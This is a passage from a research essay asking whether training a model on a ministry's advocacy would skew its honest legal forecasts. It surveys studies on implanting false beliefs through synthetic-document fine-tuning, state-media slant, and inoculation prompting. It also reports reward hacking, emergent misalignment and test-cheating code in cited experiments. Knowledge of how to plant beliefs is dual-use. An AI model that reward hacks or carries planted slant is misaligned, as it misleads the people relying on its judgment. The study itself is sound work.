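On balance, the first-person reactions seem closer to the adviser's situation. Few established facts constrain a legal judgment about the closure, as with a belief about oneself, and the adviser will ask about it outside the spokesman's role. The historical characters are closer in one respect, because their beliefs concern the outside world. A model can sound unsure of itself without misjudging a treaty, and nobody knows whether a belief about a state would spread as easily as a belief about the self.

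The columns would also contain thousands of direct arguments for the disputed claim, whereas the reactions to late buses only implied a belief. Sturgeon and colleagues used the same 300 questions for all 15 characters, so few of the answers can have been about the aether. Both experiments could therefore understate how much direct argument affects a model.

Identifying the speaker as a spokesman in every training example would make the ministry's training more like the Darwin experiment, but Wu and colleagues' results suggest that such labels help only partly. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same sentences presented as the thoughts of a man called Sam, the shift fell from 22.0 points to 16.5. Presenting the sentences as examples on a therapy worksheet reduced it to 11.2, about half the original effect.

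### The argument that a role and a belief stay apart

A supporter of the role view could put the case for the ministry like this:

1. A model represents what a speaker would say separately from what is true.
2. Training it to play a role changes only its representation of what that speaker would say.
3. Its honest assessments therefore survive the training.

There is good evidence that models can make the separation in the first premise, between what a character would believe and what is true. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's activations to distinguish claims a character would have believed from those he would have rejected. The classifier was right 95 percent of the time, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's (a cosine of −0.003). The model evidently had separate information about what Darwin would endorse and what is true.

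A model's behaviour can also show a separation between what its role would say and what it has learned is true. The research note *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* reports training that model on about 20,000 invented documents saying that Qwen3 wrongly believes some claim, such as one about the chemistry of an enzyme. In most of the harmless cases, the model asserted the claim more often when its system prompt called it Qwen3 than when the prompt called it Claude. It had learned both what "Qwen3" would say and that this was false, and the name in the prompt affected which answer it gave.

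However, the separation was incomplete. After training on the myth that the Great Wall is visible from space, the model repeated it just as often under the name Claude. It was also less likely to adopt claims that could hurt a user, such as a false claim about when a toxic gas forms. The note concludes that the model mostly behaves as Qwen3 itself, and only partly as a predictor of what Qwen3 would say.

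*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) raises the deeper objection that truthfulness may itself be a kind of persona. Accurate writers share features of style and subject, so a model can learn to recognise them and represent truth as what such people say. In support, the paper reports that fine-tuning a model on one set of facts made it more truthful on topics outside that set. If this is right, training a model to write like someone careless with facts could make it less truthful on every subject. The finding of perpendicular directions doesn't rule this out, because it concerns how truth relates to the views of particular characters, not to a general habit of accuracy.

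The second premise, that training a model to play a role doesn't change what it represents as true, fits the 300 answers well. It doesn't fit the deeper character training, which moved the characters' beliefs toward the true end of the probe's scale. It also doesn't fit emergent misalignment, if the persona explanation is right and training on bad advice amounts to training the model to play a villain.

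Playing a role can change which statements a probe classifies as true, even without training. Lampinen and colleagues gave a model a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, one on each side. The probe's classification of statements about consciousness shifted back and forth as the model took each part. A story about a conscious model had a much weaker effect, so the role seems to matter more than the subject. These shifts support the view that the model is only playing a role, since each side's speech reversed the effect of the other's. But a model trained to advocate for one country doesn't argue the other side, so its training has no opposing speeches to reverse the effect.

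In the researchers' other conversations, answers about basic science facts stayed steady, which fits the idea that playing a role changes a model's answers on contestable claims but not on settled facts. However, some of the claims that flipped in those conversations, about spiritual energy centres called chakras, weren't very contestable. The ministry's model will probably still give correct answers about when cod spawn. It is much less certain that it will still give a fair reading of the treaty, which is what the arbitration depends on.

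The conclusion also assumes that the model's answers will match its internal representations. Wu and colleagues' "incapable" models were able to answer the factual questions but put more weight on "I don't know".

The model the adviser consults is also playing a role. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes the helpful assistant as one more character, which developers teach a model to play after it has learned to predict text. If the ministry trains the model on its columns as the assistant's replies, it is retraining the same character that will answer the adviser.

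## Whether a model learns the claims in advocacy texts as facts

The model would learn claims as well as a style from the ministry's columns, since thousands of them would repeat the same few statements about the fish stock, the treaty and the neighbour's boats. It could learn these statements as facts about the dispute and repeat them when acting as an adviser, even if it no longer sounded like a spokesman.

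The best evidence on whether a model learns the claims in advocacy texts as facts comes from synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many generated texts that treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum and colleagues developed their three criteria of belief depth to test how well this method works.

### Planting a false claim

The method starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model lists kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, then plans, writes and revises examples. Slocum and colleagues mixed the resulting 40,000 documents, each about 500 tokens long, with 40,000 ordinary web texts and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture, usually training a separate copy of the model for each claim.

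They tried 24 false claims at four levels of plausibility. The last column below shows the results of their stricter, adversarial probe, which they ran on a smaller model.

| Grade | Example | Belief under challenge | Strict probe detects the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly survives | Never |
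| Event before it ends | Golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly survives | For two claims of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly survives | Usually |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gives way | Usually |

Two other methods, system prompting and AlphaEdit, did worse. Models often dropped the system prompt's claims when challenged, even though the prompt was the best of 20 that Claude wrote to be as convincing as possible. AlphaEdit directly changes selected weights to replace one association with another, such as 350°F with 450°F for baking cakes. It often taught the model one consequence of a claim without the rest.

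Models trained on the documents were much harder to talk out of the false claims. In the four-turn debates, they often responded with counterarguments that cited details from the invented world. Extra reasoning didn't help. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, switched between the true and false claims partway through its reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases, and some of those switches were to the false claim. The false claims were at least as entrenched in larger models as in smaller ones.

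### Why plausible claims took hold

The probability the original model gave a false claim was a good predictor of whether training would implant it. On most measures, it explained nearly 60 percent of the variation between claims. This may be because training multiplies a claim's odds. If it multiplied them by 20, a claim that started at 20 percent would rise to 83 percent, while one that started at 0.1 percent would reach only 2 percent. If the original model gave the ministry's reading of the treaty a 40 percent probability, the same training would raise it to 93 percent.

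Real training is less uniform than that. The model that learned the inverse cube law applied it but could still identify it as false. Gravity is connected to much else the model has learned, such as the orbits of the planets, so a model checking for errors can probably find many. A false claim that a golfer turned down a contract is probably harder to detect, because very little else depends on it.

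Most disputed national claims are more like the claim about the golfer's contract than the one about gravity. "The stock was collapsing" is a technical claim about noisy surveys, and competent lawyers could defend the ministry's reading of the treaty. The dispute may also be more recent than the model's original training data, so the columns could be the only account of it that the model has read. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, claims about such recent events were the hardest to tell from genuine knowledge. However, many of these claims denied surprising events, such as the fall of the Assad government, so the original model already found them plausible. A state's denial of a well-documented massacre, by contrast, contradicts an enormous amount of text, so the model's belief in it might be brittle even after training.

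The ministry's 5,000 replies to journalists may be enough to have this effect. Belief typically emerged after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and for plausible claims a smaller set repeated many times also worked well. Models trained on 40,000 rewordings of a single description answered direct questions about the claim as well as models trained on more varied documents, but they used it less in related reasoning. A ministry that trained on speeches, columns and press releases together might therefore implant its claims more deeply than one that used only replies to journalists. The conversational format of those replies could also reduce the effect. When Slocum and colleagues used conversations instead of documents, they found that training only on the assistant's words produced weaker belief than training on both sides, and training only on the assistant's words is the usual practice.

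All 24 claims were false statements of fact, which probably make up the smallest part of a ministry's columns. Models may absorb contestable judgments differently. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 56,000 documents to teach Llama 3.3 70B that reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, is compatible with good behaviour. This did not prevent the broad misalignment that learning to reward hack can cause. A planted belief about what is acceptable may therefore influence a model less than a planted belief about oven temperatures. "The treaty plainly allows emergency closures" is partly a claim about the text and partly a judgment about how to read it, so neither experiment shows how deeply a model would absorb it.

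### Marking the texts as false

If the ministry told the model that the columns are advocacy, the model might still learn their plausible claims as facts. Slocum and colleagues tested much blunter warnings. In one version, they began every document with a sentence saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another, they added a preamble identifying the false parts. Both warnings reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in plausible ones. Labeling the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan" worked no better.

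The models could understand the warnings. When asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, they cited the disclaimer and identified the contents as false. During training, they either didn't use this ability or used it and still learned the claims as facts.

An instruction to pretend was much better at preventing belief. The researchers trained the model on conversations with a system prompt that contained the false story, labeled it false, and included the instruction "you must pretend as if these facts are true". When tested without that prompt, the trained model did not believe the claims, even the plausible ones. Putting the same kind of instruction at the top of a document reduced belief but did not always prevent it.

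Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction gives the model a role to play, so training may change how it behaves in that role without changing its ordinary truthful character. This would support the role view. A more mundane explanation is that the system prompt already contained the false story, so the model could predict the replies without storing anything new in its weights. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the preamble on the documents also summarised the false story, and the model still learned plausible claims as facts.

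The ministry could not copy this instruction exactly. "Pretend that the treaty allows emergency closures" tells the model that the treaty doesn't, and the ministry neither knows that nor would want its opponent's lawyers to find it in a training file. It could tell the model to argue the point whether or not it is true. Slocum and colleagues did not test an instruction that leaves the truth open. (Inoculation prompting, which asks for an unwanted trait during training, relies on a similar idea.)

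### Belief that depends on the prompt

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) also deliberately tried to make belief conditional, by training one model to believe any claim placed in a marked part of its system prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, with each document's claim placed in the marked part before it. They then put new claims there and counted how often the model acted on them without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9 percent in the original model to 65 percent after training on 100 claims and 86 percent after 10,000.

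The model's activations also changed. Sutradhar and Roger used a tool that translates activations from the middle layers into words, and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken" among the top ten words. Just after reading a false claim in the marked part, the original model averaged 0.53 such terms per layer, compared with 0.01 for the trained model. But the new beliefs were weaker under pressure than those from ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning. In a test with 80 claims, the model still held the false claim after two rebuttals in 47 percent of conversations.

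The adviser depends on how the model behaves when the marked part is absent. Without it, a model trained on the documents alone went along with false claims 56 percent of the time. To prevent this, the researchers added ordinary requests with the marked part missing, empty or irrelevant, answered as the original model had answered them. They also had to keep the learning rate low, so that the weights changed in smaller steps. Belief without the marked part stayed at the original model's level at the lowest of three rates but rose at both higher rates. All three rates worked equally well when the claim was present, so a ministry that checked only its spokesman would miss the difference.

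A ministry could borrow the method by putting its official line in a marked part of the prompt for press work and omitting it when the adviser asks. But Sutradhar and Roger mostly tested claims that the model had never trained on. The ministry's model would have trained on the same claims in thousands of columns, so it might repeat more of them to the adviser even when the prompt omits them. Model size may also matter. A model with 27 billion weights usually followed the marked claims but said they came from the prompt, and it acted on them without saying so at most 20 percent of the time. It seems to have treated them more as instructions than as knowledge, which would suit an adviser better than a journalist.

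Ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning also affected models' beliefs about subjects unrelated to the planted claim. Sutradhar and Roger asked 25 models, each trained on a single false claim, whether various things were real, including an invented "Ondari River". On average, the models gave invented things a 34 percent probability of being real, compared with 1 percent in the original model and 12 percent in the prompt-conditioned one. Their confidence in real things stayed about the same. Training on confident documents about one falsehood had apparently made the models readier to accept others, so a ministry that allowed falsehoods into its columns might end up with an adviser that also accepts falsehoods the columns never mentioned.

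### Repetition and reliable sources

A model trained on conflicting texts has to end up somewhere, and being wrong doesn't necessarily put a claim at a disadvantage. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. He then measured

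share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false)),

where the sum covers every wrong answer that his error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores 50 percent. With random errors, a model with 86 million weights scored 59.0 percent, so it had partly filtered them out. When the wrong answers all followed one consistent false rule, it scored 48.8 percent, which shows no preference for the truth. A different consistent rule, which corrupted only the first step of each problem, gave 55.6 percent, so consistency doesn't always protect an error.

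Ministries take care to be consistent. If 20 press officers each made different mistakes about fishing catch figures, a model might average some of them out, but it would be less likely to discount a false claim that all 20 repeated. The evidence for this comes from tiny models doing arithmetic and algebra, so it is only a rough guide to how a large model would handle claims about a treaty.

When texts conflict, models also favour some kinds over others. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on biographies of invented people, giving each person one set of details in one style and a conflicting set in another. Afterwards, the model gave the newspaper-style version a higher probability than the novel-style version in 63.9 percent of test statements, and a higher probability than the social media version in 60.7 percent. Li and colleagues think that models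 learn which kinds of text tend to agree with everything else they read. To test this, they attributed conflicting details to two groups of made-up newspapers. The model favoured the group that other texts supported more, and favoured neither when support was equal. Press releases and newspaper columns are written in the style that models favour.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) showed that a model can learn how reliable a particular source is. They marked statements with one of two random strings, one for statements that matched the answers elsewhere in the training data and one for statements that contradicted them. When the model then trained on new statements, it absorbed more from those marked with the reliable string. The difference was small, though, and the model also partly absorbed the statements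 marked with the unreliable string.

Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, found that belief was about the same whether their documents cited famous institutions, fictional ones or none. The two results are compatible because these documents all agreed with each other, so there was no conflict between sources to resolve. The ministry's training set would also contain only one side, unless somebody deliberately added the neighbour's.

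Repeating a claim within a conversation can also affect a model's answers. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information in the prompt. The models' answers favored government and newspaper sources over individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's information could reverse this. If an adviser pastes in five press releases making the same point, the model may therefore give that point extra weight, on top of any effect from training.

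### When every fact is true

Carefully selected facts probably make up much of a ministry's advocacy, and they could shift a forecast without teaching the model anything false. Suppose tribunals have ruled on 20 emergency closures, and the state that closed its waters lost 12 of the cases. A model that knows all 20 rulings and weights them equally puts the chance of losing at 60 percent. The ministry's columns describe the eight wins accurately, over and over, and never mention the losses. If training makes each win count *w* times as much as each loss in the model's estimate, then

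P(lose) = 12 / (12 + 8*w*).

The chance is 60 percent when *w* is 1, 43 percent when *w* is 2 and 30 percent when *w* is 3.5. At 30 percent, the ministry turns down the 40-million-euro settlement, as it would if the model had learned a falsehood. A fact-checker would approve every column. A truth probe might also find nothing wrong, because the model would still represent all 12 losses as real.

Selected facts can also correct a forecast. Suppose the original model's training data covered all 12 losses but only five of the eight wins. Its estimate of the chance of losing would be 12 out of 17, or 71 percent, and training on the other three wins would lower it to the correct 60 percent. So a shift in the state's favor doesn't by itself show that the columns did harm.

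Nobody appears to have trained a model only on true, one-sided facts and then measured its forecasts, so the size of *w* is unknown. The nearest evidence is that Slocum and colleagues' models tended to bring up the subject of their training when answering other questions. One mentioned Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, when asked how US regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases. In a related test, the researchers told models that their recent training had included either something true or something false, and asked what it was. The models mentioned the implanted subject about equally often in both cases. How often a model brings up a subject therefore seems to depend on repetition in training rather than on whether the model treats the claim as true, so training on accurate facts would presumably have the same effect. But a model that mentions the eight wins more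 often doesn't necessarily give them more weight in a forecast.

A person who knows that press offices publicise only their successes can allow for it. A model may have learned this too, but the tests with disclaimers give reason to doubt that it would make the same allowance during training. In those tests, models learned plausible claims from documents they could identify as false.

The ministry could test for selection by again training two copies of the model on opposite sides, this time only on true facts, and asking each for a forecast and then for a list of all the relevant rulings. If both copies listed the same 20 rulings but one put the chance of losing at 35 percent and the other at 65, the gap would come from how they weighted the rulings rather than from missing information. The adviser might then get a better forecast by asking for the list first. In one experiment, having human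 negotiators write down the weaknesses of their own case removed the bias, and a model that can still recall the 12 losses can at least list them before it gives a forecast.

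## National slant in existing models

State media are the closest text to the ministry's columns that language models have already trained on in large quantities. Several teams have used existing models as natural experiments to look for the effects of such text, or for national slant of any origin. They compare answers across languages, stages of training or versions of the same model. Most of the comparisons measure how favourably a model writes about a state, or which side it picks when it has to choose. Only one of the studies comes close to measuring accuracy, which is what the legal adviser needs.

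### State media as training text

Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated (*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, *Nature*, 2026). They compared five-word sequences and found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 percent of the total. That is about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate was as high as 24 percent. Commercial models could also complete distinctive phrases from state media 3 to 10 percent of the time, at least as often as phrases from the general web. Their undisclosed training data therefore probably contains similar text.

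To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team trained Llama 2 13B further on state media and compared its answers about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics with the original model's. After only 6,400 documents, not many more than the ministry's 5,000 replies to journalists, the retrained model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80 percent of the time when prompted in Chinese. Training on state-scripted news had a larger effect than training on other Chinese text, so practice in Chinese doesn't explain the result, according to Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026). The effect also carried over to other languages, especially those with similar writing systems.

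If the training had done nothing, each version would have given the more favourable answer about half the time. The 80 percent figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much, so a slightly warmer tone in most answers could produce it. It also measures favourable wording rather than accuracy, and a more favourable answer isn't always less accurate.

This is still the published experiment closest to the ministry's plan, because it trains a model on text that serves a state and then tests it with questions that don't assign it a side. The main difference is that Llama learned to continue news articles, not to answer journalists as a spokesman. Llama was never given a separate role as an advocate, so the result doesn't show whether a model could confine its advocacy to that role.

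### The same question in another language

Outsiders can't retrain most commercial models, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs of the same effect by asking these models about China in both Chinese and English. Nine people compared the answers without knowing which language each came from, and rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3 percent of comparisons. The pattern held for questions from real users, and for questions about Russia and North Korea.

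Hendrix (2026) explains in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* that the team then compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its language. Where the press is less free, models' answers were more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, language made little difference, or answers in the national language were slightly less favourable.

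This is only a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. People there may write cautiously about the government even when they aren't repeating a state newspaper. According to Hendrix, the researchers suspect that the slant comes from how models are trained, not from a direct effort to manipulate them.

Newer models also answer differently in different languages. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. He calculated

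balance = mean agreement with pro-Russian statements − mean agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements,

which can run from −100 to 100. The balance was −70.5 in Ukrainian and −45.0 in Russian, so the models leaned toward Ukraine even in Russian, but less strongly. Countries whose languages produced more Russia-leaning answers also tended to give Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (a correlation of −0.71).

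Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda in the training data could explain the pattern, but he didn't trace any. The least pro-Ukrainian balance, −27.3, came from Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. A model that understands Sango poorly might give every statement a middling rating, which would also bring the balance closer to zero. The ratings measure agreement with each side's framing, and some statements concern questions with no factual answer, such as whether sanctions on Russia are justified.

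The same model can give an official different assessments of a dispute depending on the language of the question. If the ministry trains its model on columns in the national language, the adviser should also ask her question in a second language. Matching answers wouldn't prove that the assessment is sound, since the slant in Llama 2 carried over to other languages.

### Before and after post-training

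In pre-training, a model learns to predict text, and the result is called a base model. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then turns the base model into an assistant.

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared the base and chat versions of seven open models, four from China and three from Western companies. The models read about invented incidents between two countries and chose which country had acted more justifiably. In one incident, a country shot down a foreign military aircraft that had entered its airspace, and the two sides disagreed about whether the incursion was deliberate or a navigation error. The researchers tested 28 pairs of countries in English, French and Chinese. They also swapped the countries' roles and asked which country had acted *less* justifiably. Their main analysis uses the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the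 preferred answer usually flipped when the question changed from "more" to "less", as a real preference should.

They measured preference as log *P*(A) − log *P*(B), where *P* is the probability the model gave to each answer. These are the averages for the Chinese models in English, converted to a probability of choosing China:

| Model | Developer | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
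| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | 46% | 95% |
| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu | 19% | 48% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan | 44% | 54% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI | 38% | 33% |

Three of the four Chinese models moved toward China in post-training, and all three Western models moved away from it. Bladon and Bent therefore report that six of the seven shifted in the direction associated with the developer's country or region. The figures only measure a preference for or against China, so they don't show that each model came to favour its own state. Mistral, which is French, disfavoured France when asked in English and favoured it only when asked in French.

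Seven models is also a small sample. If each had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight. A test that accounts for the size of the shifts gives stronger evidence (*p* = 0.032). But two of the base models are hard to interpret. Mistral's put only 0.04 percent of its probability on the two permitted answers, and GLM's behaved so unlike the others that it may already have had some post-training. Without these two, four of the remaining five models fit the pattern.

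Qwen shows the clearest slant. Telling it to answer as neutrally as possible lowered its probability of finding China's action more justified only from 96 percent to 80. It also preferred an invented country called Zhaodong to one called Bretherland, a preference that can't come from facts about either. But when Qwen wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, it picked China hardly more often than the other country, although its probabilities still leaned toward China. The adviser would normally ask for reasons, so the forced choices may overstate the slant she would see.

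A forced choice doesn't test accuracy either, because an invented incident has no verdict to check the answer against. Swapping the countries' roles still helps. If a model sides with China both when China shoots down the aircraft and when China loses it, at least one of those judgments is hard to defend, unless something else about the two countries justifies treating them differently.

### The dispute over where slant enters

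Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training. Waight and colleagues trace it to state media in the training data, most of which a model encounters in pre-training. The two conclusions may be compatible, because the studies measured different things. A model could learn flattering phrases about China's leaders without siding with China over an invented airspace incident. Bladon and Bent's scenarios also leave out Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tiananmen, where the influence of state media might be strongest.

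Bladon and Bent's multiple-choice test may also miss a slant that a base model would show in longer text. They accept that post-training might reveal an existing bias instead of creating one. They think this is less likely for Qwen, because its base version put almost all its probability on the two allowed answers and still showed no clear preference.

Some of their own data supports the pre-training explanation. All seven base models leaned further toward China in Chinese than in English, by between 0.06 and 0.81 on the log scale. Except for GLM's, these base models presumably had no post-training, so their pre-training text is the most likely cause. The translations are another possible cause, because Claude translated the scenarios in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency. Chinese prompts did not shift the chat models any more reliably than the base models.

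Waight and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2 shows that state media can shift a model, but not how much of that shift would survive post-training. Both conclusions could be partly right, with pre-training supplying the associations and post-training affecting which of them appear in answers. Researchers could settle the question by asking saved copies of one model, from every stage of its training, the questions from both studies. Bladon and Bent suggest doing this with OLMo, an open model with published intermediate versions.

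The ministry could run into either problem. It could train on its columns as documents, much as Waight and colleagues did with state news, or as the assistant's own replies, which is closer to post-training. Neither study is grounds for treating either method as safe.

### Regional models that drifted unexpectedly

Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, come closest to testing accuracy. They took Google's Gemma 3 12B and three models that other developers had fine-tuned from it, and asked each about ten Russian disinformation narratives. These included the claims that Ukraine has a Nazi regime and that the 2014 Euromaidan protests were an American coup. Each model had to divide 100 percent between the narrative and the factual or internationally recognised position. When the researchers asked in Russian for a structured analysis, the averages were as follows:

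| Model | Intended users | Probability given to the recognised position |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | General | 70% |
| Lapa | Ukrainian | 50.5% |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian | 77.5% |
| Saiga | Russian | 78% |

The Russian-oriented model rejected the disinformation most firmly. The two Ukrainian-oriented models moved away from Gemma in opposite directions, and Lapa was the most receptive to Russian claims in all three languages tested.

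The widest gap was on the Nazi regime claim, where Lapa gave the recognised position a 30 percent probability and Saiga gave it 95 percent. If we count that position as true, Lapa's squared error is 0.49 and Saiga's is 0.0025. Both models listed mostly the same facts, including the far right's poor election results, but Saiga classed the opposing arguments as propaganda while Lapa treated them as a legitimate historical view. The ministry's model could go wrong in the same way on the emergency closure rulings.

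The models differed less on subjects with an extensive historical record, which the interpretation of a single fisheries treaty lacks. All four gave 75 percent to the recognised position on the annexation of Crimea when asked in Russian, and even Lapa stayed at 60 percent or above on the atrocities in Bucha.

The percentages can contradict the model's written answer and change with the wording of the question. Asked in Russian whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, Gemma wrote that the evidence for this was significantly stronger, but gave it a probability of 35 percent. When the question was phrased more conversationally, the figure rose to 75 percent. Some of the narratives, such as the one about NATO's expansion, also involve real disagreement over interpretation, so the study partly tests accuracy and partly tests agreement with a recognised view.

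Nobody seems to have intended Lapa's drift. Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Lapa's training text was mostly literary and everyday Ukrainian, while Saiga's included Russian political journalism that rebuts these narratives. They didn't examine the training data, so this is a guess.

A developer's nationality doesn't reliably predict a model's slant either. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) had four models choose between national accounts of historical events. GigaChat-Max, a Russian model, chose the American account over the Soviet one 64 percent of the time. On disputes between the US and China, Qwen 2.5 72B chose the American account in 31 percent of answers and the Chinese account in 21 percent, although the smaller Qwen 2.5 strongly favoured China in Bladon and Bent's test. The US–China comparison covers only 14 events, but the conflicting results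 suggest that one kind of question may not be enough to judge a model. All four models chose the Chinese account at least 92 percent of the time when told to answer as a "Chinese patriot", but their response to an instruction isn't evidence of what training would do.

A ministry that picks only columns that support its own side has less reason than Lapa's developers to expect the model to drift against that side on the closure. On subjects the columns don't cover, it should measure the direction of any drift before assuming the drift will favor its state.

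### Telling the model where the user is from

The adviser may reveal her side just by asking about "our" chance of losing. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, tested a similar cue on seven open models. They gave each model a scenario in which one country's forces violate international law against another country, and opened the prompt with "I'm a law student from" one of the two. They then calculated

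index = (answers shifted toward the user's country − answers shifted away from it) / all answers compared.

The index ranged from 0.03 to 0.12, and only Qwen3.5-397B's 0.12 was statistically significant. In that model, 21 percent of comparisons shifted toward the user's country and 9 percent away. MiniMax-M2.7's answers shifted more often in both directions, 33 percent toward and 23 percent away. A stated nationality therefore has only a small net effect, but it can still change the particular answer an adviser reads.

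Claude Opus 4.5 rated how favourably each answer treated the two countries, so this study measures even-handed wording and argument, not accuracy. In the main experiment, the researchers swapped the countries' roles and found that all seven models treated states in conflict or tension less evenly than fictional or uncontested ones. However, much of the raw difference was noise. On a scale from 0 to 15, answers differed by an average of 3.78 when the researchers swapped the countries and by 2.54 when they only reworded the opening line. The ministry needs a similar baseline, or it may mistake ordinary variation for the effect of its training.

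A law student is also different from a government lawyer, and none of the seven models had been trained on columns arguing for the user's state. After such training, the words "our state" might prompt a model to advocate, much as mentioning a fishing trip prompted bad behaviour in the model trained on poisonous fish recipes. The adviser could check by asking about the same case three times, once as an official of her own state, once as an official of the neighbouring state and once without saying who she is.

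### Why none of these models is a trained advocate

To isolate the effect of advocacy training, researchers would need to know what text a model was trained on and why that text was chosen, and they would need a copy of the model from before the advocacy training. They rarely have all of this for existing models.

| Comparison | Do the weights differ? | Training text behind the difference | Purpose of the training |
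|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with and without state media | Yes | Known | To test the effect of the text |
| Base and chat versions | Yes | Undisclosed | To build an assistant, with any national aim unknown |
| Gemma 3 and its regional versions | Yes | Not examined | To serve speakers of a language |
| One model in several languages | No | Undisclosed | Mixed |
| One model with different stated nationalities | No | Undisclosed | Mixed |

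Even Qwen's large shift has several possible causes. Alibaba might have rewarded answers that favour China, or its raters might have preferred them without being told to. The shift could also be a side effect of training the model to be helpful or to avoid certain subjects. Bladon and Bent can't tell these causes apart because developers disclose too little about post-training. If Alibaba never trained Qwen to persuade anyone, its slant would show that a model can come to favour a state without advocacy training, but it wouldn't show what advocacy training would add.

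The ministry could adapt the Llama 2 experiment, which avoids most of these problems. It would train one copy of its model on the columns and another on an equal amount of neutral writing about fisheries. It would then ask both to forecast the results of past arbitrations that neither had encountered, including some between other states. The ministry could check each forecast against the ruling, whereas Waight and colleagues could only report which answers sounded more favourable to the government.

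## Training methods meant to keep advocacy inside its role

If the fisheries ministry still wants one trained model for both jobs, it could try to train the model to argue for the state only when asked. The best-studied way to do this is inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction to the training examples telling the model to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out after training. In several experiments, this made the behaviour much rarer when the instruction was absent.

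### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Two teams published the method in October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give the clearest example in *Inoculation Prompting*. They took short maths questions, rewrote every answer in Spanish and in capital letters, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the result. The model learned both habits and kept them on other subjects. The team then repeated the training on the same answers, with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. When tested without that prompt, the new model almost never wrote in Spanish, even though all its training answers were in Spanish, but it still often used capitals. Training with a prompt about capitals instead had the opposite effect.

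Tan and colleagues also tried the method against emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow narrow training on bad examples. They trained models on insecure code, answers that cheat on a task, or odd artistic tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three datasets made models misaligned on unrelated questions. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example prevented most of this misalignment.

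In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained smaller models on four kinds of data, each teaching a useful skill along with an unwanted behavior.

| Useful skill | Bad habit | What the added instruction did |
|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | Passing only the test shown in the question | Asked for code that fails on all other inputs |
| Scoring restaurant reviews | Giving high scores to reviews that mention ambience | Said that such reviews score higher |
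| Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Told the model to behave as if the user were right |
| Writing persuasive replies on Reddit | Abuse | Asked for a mean and disrespectful reply |

With a well-chosen instruction, models showed the bad habit less often in all four cases and mostly kept the skill. In one coding experiment, models trained with two of the four instructions wrote more correct solutions than before training, even though every training answer was a cheat.

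The Reddit data is the closest to advocacy. It contained 24,000 replies from Change My View, a forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, and the researchers had selected replies that were both persuasive and toxic. Four of the five instructions reduced abuse more than telling the trained model to be nice did, and a language model rated the resulting replies as slightly more persuasive. But the researchers wanted the model to be persuasive everywhere, while the ministry wants to confine persuasion to one role. The result is therefore more relevant to removing insults from the ministry's columns than to keeping advocacy out of the model's advice.

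### Why the instruction helps

Tan and colleagues propose that once a prompt has made Spanish likely, the Spanish words in a training answer are no longer surprising, so training puts less pressure on the weights to make Spanish likely in general. This fits their finding that the instruction has to describe the behaviour. For the insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the model's code worked, but a similar one that mentioned only writing code for users did not.

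Wichers and colleagues put the idea into a simple model:

*s*′ = *s* + *k*(*t* − *e*)

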